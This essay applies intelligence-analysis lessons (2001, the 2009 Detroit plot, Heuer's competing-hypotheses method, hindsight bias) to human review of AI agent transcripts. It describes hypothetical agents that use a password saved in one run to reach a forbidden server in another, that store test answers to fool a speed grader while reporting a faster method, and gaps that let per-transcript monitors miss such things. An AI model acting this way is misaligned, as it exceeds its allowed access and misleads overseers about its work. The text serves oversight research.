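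Reforms after 2001 did not solve the problem. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria five weeks earlier. In 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points at which the government could have done better. The State Department had not revoked Abdulmutallab's visa. A CIA search for his name was too narrow to find key reports, and some FBI analysts could not open relevant reports because a computer account was misconfigured. The committee also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat.

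The economist Thomas Schelling had described this kind of gap in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he lists dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise. Bryant quotes a similar criticism of Canadian military intelligence for handling different parts of the same puzzle in separate centres.

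After putting reports in one place, an analyst must still work out how they connect. The textbook *Intelligence Analysis* distinguishes pieces of evidence from the ideas that connect them. After a bombing, a video of two men with backpacks becomes important when an investigator thinks the bombs were small enough to fit in a backpack. A report can also become more important later. In an example from the National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), a person's journey makes last week's report of a leadership meeting more believable. An analyst who discarded that report may need to find it again.

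### Misbehavior spread over several transcripts

A reviewer of one transcript usually has a much easier job than an intelligence analyst. Intelligence reports come from sources who may be mistaken or lying, and the adversary tries to hide important events. A complete transcript contains every command the agent ran through its tools, in order, with the results. The reviewer can often rerun a program to check a claim. Missing reasoning and truncated outputs leave gaps, but reviewers rarely have to infer a whole event from a few fragments.

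This advantage shrinks when misbehavior spans several runs. Suppose an agent in one run saves a password to a shared file, and an agent in another run uses it to log in to a server that its instructions forbid it to use. The first transcript might look like careless note-taking and the second like an ordinary login. A reviewer who reads 240 random transcripts out of 10,000 has a 4.7% chance of opening at least one of them, but about a 0.06% chance of opening both.

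Reading more transcripts is a very inefficient way to improve those odds. If the reviewer opens either transcript and thinks the password file is odd, searching for the file's name will find the other run in minutes. This is the equivalent of the fuller name search that the CIA did not run in 2009. But if two people read one transcript each, both may dismiss a minor oddity. A scanner that judges one transcript at a time has the same limitation.

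Searching for every possible connection between transcripts would create many new false alarms. An archive of 10,000 transcripts contains about 50 million pairs. If one harmless pair in a million shared a suspicious feature by chance, the team would have 50 false leads. The team could reduce that number by looking for features that few runs should share, such as an unusual account name or web address.

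A team could keep a shared list of these names, along with suspicions too weak to justify a report. When a new entry matched an old one, somebody would reread both transcripts. One person should be responsible for each open lead, because otherwise everyone may assume a colleague is checking it. None of the experiments described here tested such a list on agent transcripts, but it would address the omissions of 2001 and 2009 better than telling reviewers to pay closer attention.

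### Why some failures may be unavoidable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that reforms could not eliminate intelligence failures. Evidence is often ambiguous, and agencies that lower their threshold for issuing a warning will raise more false alarms, the trade-off that signal detection theory describes. False alarms can make people less willing to believe the next warning.

In the spring of 1973, Egyptian military preparations led Israel to call up some of its reserves at considerable expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israel's military intelligence judged war unlikely. The government ordered a general mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, hours before the attack. A more sensitive warning system might have helped in October, but Israel's leaders had just seen how expensive acting on a warning could be.

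Betts also thought that reforms tend to fade. An agency can appoint somebody to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues may stop listening to a person who objects as part of the job. Better analysis may also change nothing, because leaders sometimes hear a correct warning and dismiss it. Similarly, a review team could escalate a serious transcript and the managers responsible for the agent could take no action.

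Even if some failures are inevitable, better evidence can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Correcting a computer account or searching for a name properly takes little effort and does not require anyone to lower their standard for a warning. Betts's argument applies most strongly to the ambiguous cases that remain after a team fixes such mistakes.

When to escalate also depends on how much harm a delay could allow. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must choose between warning a leader now and waiting for more evidence as a crisis develops. A finished transcript will not change while a reviewer checks it, so waiting for a second opinion usually does no harm beyond the delay. But if the same agent is still working with access to real systems, it could do more harm in the meantime, and the reviewer should escalate more readily.

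### Comparing several explanations of a transcript

Heuer's best-known remedy for fixed expectations is a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each.
3. Put both in a table and ask which evidence distinguishes between the explanations.
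4. Revise the explanations and remove evidence that fits them all.
5. Try to disprove each explanation.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what later events would change the conclusion.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program, and the grader reports that the running time has fallen from 90 seconds to 0.2 seconds. The agent may have found a faster method, it may have stored the answers to the test inputs, or the grader's timer may be broken.

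| Evidence | Faster method | Stored answers | Broken timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The closing message describes a faster method | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The agent opened the file of test inputs | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A second timer also shows 0.2 seconds on the test inputs | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
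| The program takes 88 seconds on a new input of the same size | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The first three rows fit every explanation, so a reviewer could count them as support whether they expected honest work or cheating. The last two rows rule out the faster method and the broken timer, and both come from new checks rather than more reading. Before reporting the agent, the reviewer should try another new input, since the conclusion depends heavily on the 88-second result.

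Heuer uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements were consistent with every possible answer, because he might say one thing and do another, so they didn't help decide between the answers. An agent's closing message should be treated the same way, since the agent could report success whether or not it succeeded. Heuer also warns against ruling out deception because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs.

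However, labelling evidence only as consistent or inconsistent can hide how strongly it favours one explanation. Suppose agents that store answers open the test inputs three times as often as agents that work honestly. Opening the inputs is consistent with both explanations, but it favours stored answers by three to one. Three independent clues of that strength would together favour stored answers by 27 to one, yet the table would show no inconsistency. Heuer allows analysts to enter probabilities instead of labels, which avoids the problem if they can estimate the probabilities reasonably well.

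*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) argues more broadly that Heuer treats failures as psychological and says little about errors of logic or about what would justify a conclusion. An analyst can fill in a table without bias and still draw a bad inference from it.

### Whether the method works

The early tests were mildly encouraging. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) summarises several. In one, analysts worked on cases with and without a computer tool for the method. They found the tool easy to use and expected it to make their work more thorough, but these were opinions, not measurements of accuracy. In another, at the Naval Postgraduate School, people who used the tool considered no more evidence or hypotheses than people who used the method by hand.

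Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2004 at MITRE, a research organisation. Participants had to explain an explosion on the battleship Iowa, and some used a paper version of the method. Everyone showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view already held. People using the method distorted the evidence less, and Pirolli reports that the benefit was stronger among people who were not expert analysts. Lehner and colleagues published the experiment in 2008 and reported that the method reduced bias only for participants without professional experience in analysis.

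Pirolli's team also tested a version for groups and found that groups whose members started with different biases showed less confirmation bias than groups whose members shared one. But the diverse groups did no better than people working alone, and Pirolli suggests that the effort of working together cancelled out any further benefit. For a review team, this is a reason to avoid discussing a doubtful transcript only with colleagues who already agree about it, though it doesn't show that every doubtful transcript needs a group discussion.

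Later experiments measured accuracy, and their results were less favourable to the method. In 2018 the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a test with 50 intelligence analysts. Half had recently trained in the method and used it, and the other half used any approach they liked. Each analyst received information about an imaginary population and judged the probability that a person belonged to each of several groups, which the researchers could calculate exactly.

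Analysts using the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. In a 2019 article, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined analysts' written working on a similar task. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

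Two statistical corrections worked much better in the 2018 experiment. The researchers scaled each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which together cut the average error by 61%. If a reviewer gives the three explanations in the table probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30%, the total is 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 43%, 36% and 21%, which the team can then average with a colleague's independent estimates.

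Participants in all these experiments interpreted evidence they were given. The experiments did not test whether the method would lead a reviewer to run the program on a new input, which was its main benefit in the invented case. At 30 minutes a transcript, the method would also take 120 hours to apply to 240 transcripts, so a team with 40 hours could use it only on a few disputed cases. For those, averaging independent estimates has better experimental support than filling in a full table, though listing rival explanations may still help a reviewer think of a useful check.

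### Hindsight and how to guard against it

Investigators studied Pearl Harbor and the 2001 attacks because the outcomes were disastrous, and they knew those outcomes when they read the warnings. Heuer's chapter on hindsight (CIA, 1999) describes experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

In one experiment, people read a 150-word account of a struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chance of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Another group, told that the British had won but asked to judge the chance from the earlier facts alone, gave 57.2%. Across six such experiments with 547 people, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability and changed which facts people considered relevant.

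People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the chances of various events. Three to six months later, 84% of those tested remembered their estimates for events they believed had happened as higher than they were. Warning people about hindsight bias and asking them to correct for it did not remove it. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* notes that critics of analysts therefore tend to exaggerate how well they would have done.

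Studying only failures can also mislead, because a feature that nearly all failures share may be just as common in successes. This was true of failed tool calls on SciCode.

One reply is to study successes as well. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the 1941 attack with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in time for the government to respond. The comparison helps, but it covers only two famous crises. A review team can compare its missed cases with thousands of ordinary runs, which historians of surprise attacks can seldom do.

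Another reply is that some findings do not depend on what analysts should have predicted. Whether the FBI analysts' computer account worked is a question of fact, so the 2009 findings are more solid than a claim that somebody should have recognised the plot. Even so, investigators look for the searches that would have found the attacker, not the many unrun searches that would have found nothing. They can more easily show that analysts omitted something than that the omission was unreasonable at the time.

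Heuer says it may help investigators to ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the same evidence. A transcript reviewer would ask whether the suspicious messages could equally have come from a harmless run. A National Academies report on intelligence analysis describes a procedure for physicians that counters hindsight bias. In the original experiment, by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct.

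Transcript reviewers can go further, because they can repeat the original decision. A team could place a missed transcript, unlabelled, among nine ordinary ones and give the set to ten reviewers who know nothing about the incident. If eight flag it and few flag the others, the first reviewer probably had a lapse. If only one flags it, the evidence was harder to recognise than it now seems, and the team should look at its instructions or tools before blaming the reviewer. At ten minutes a transcript, this would take nearly 17 hours of reviewers' time in total, so it makes sense only for serious misses.
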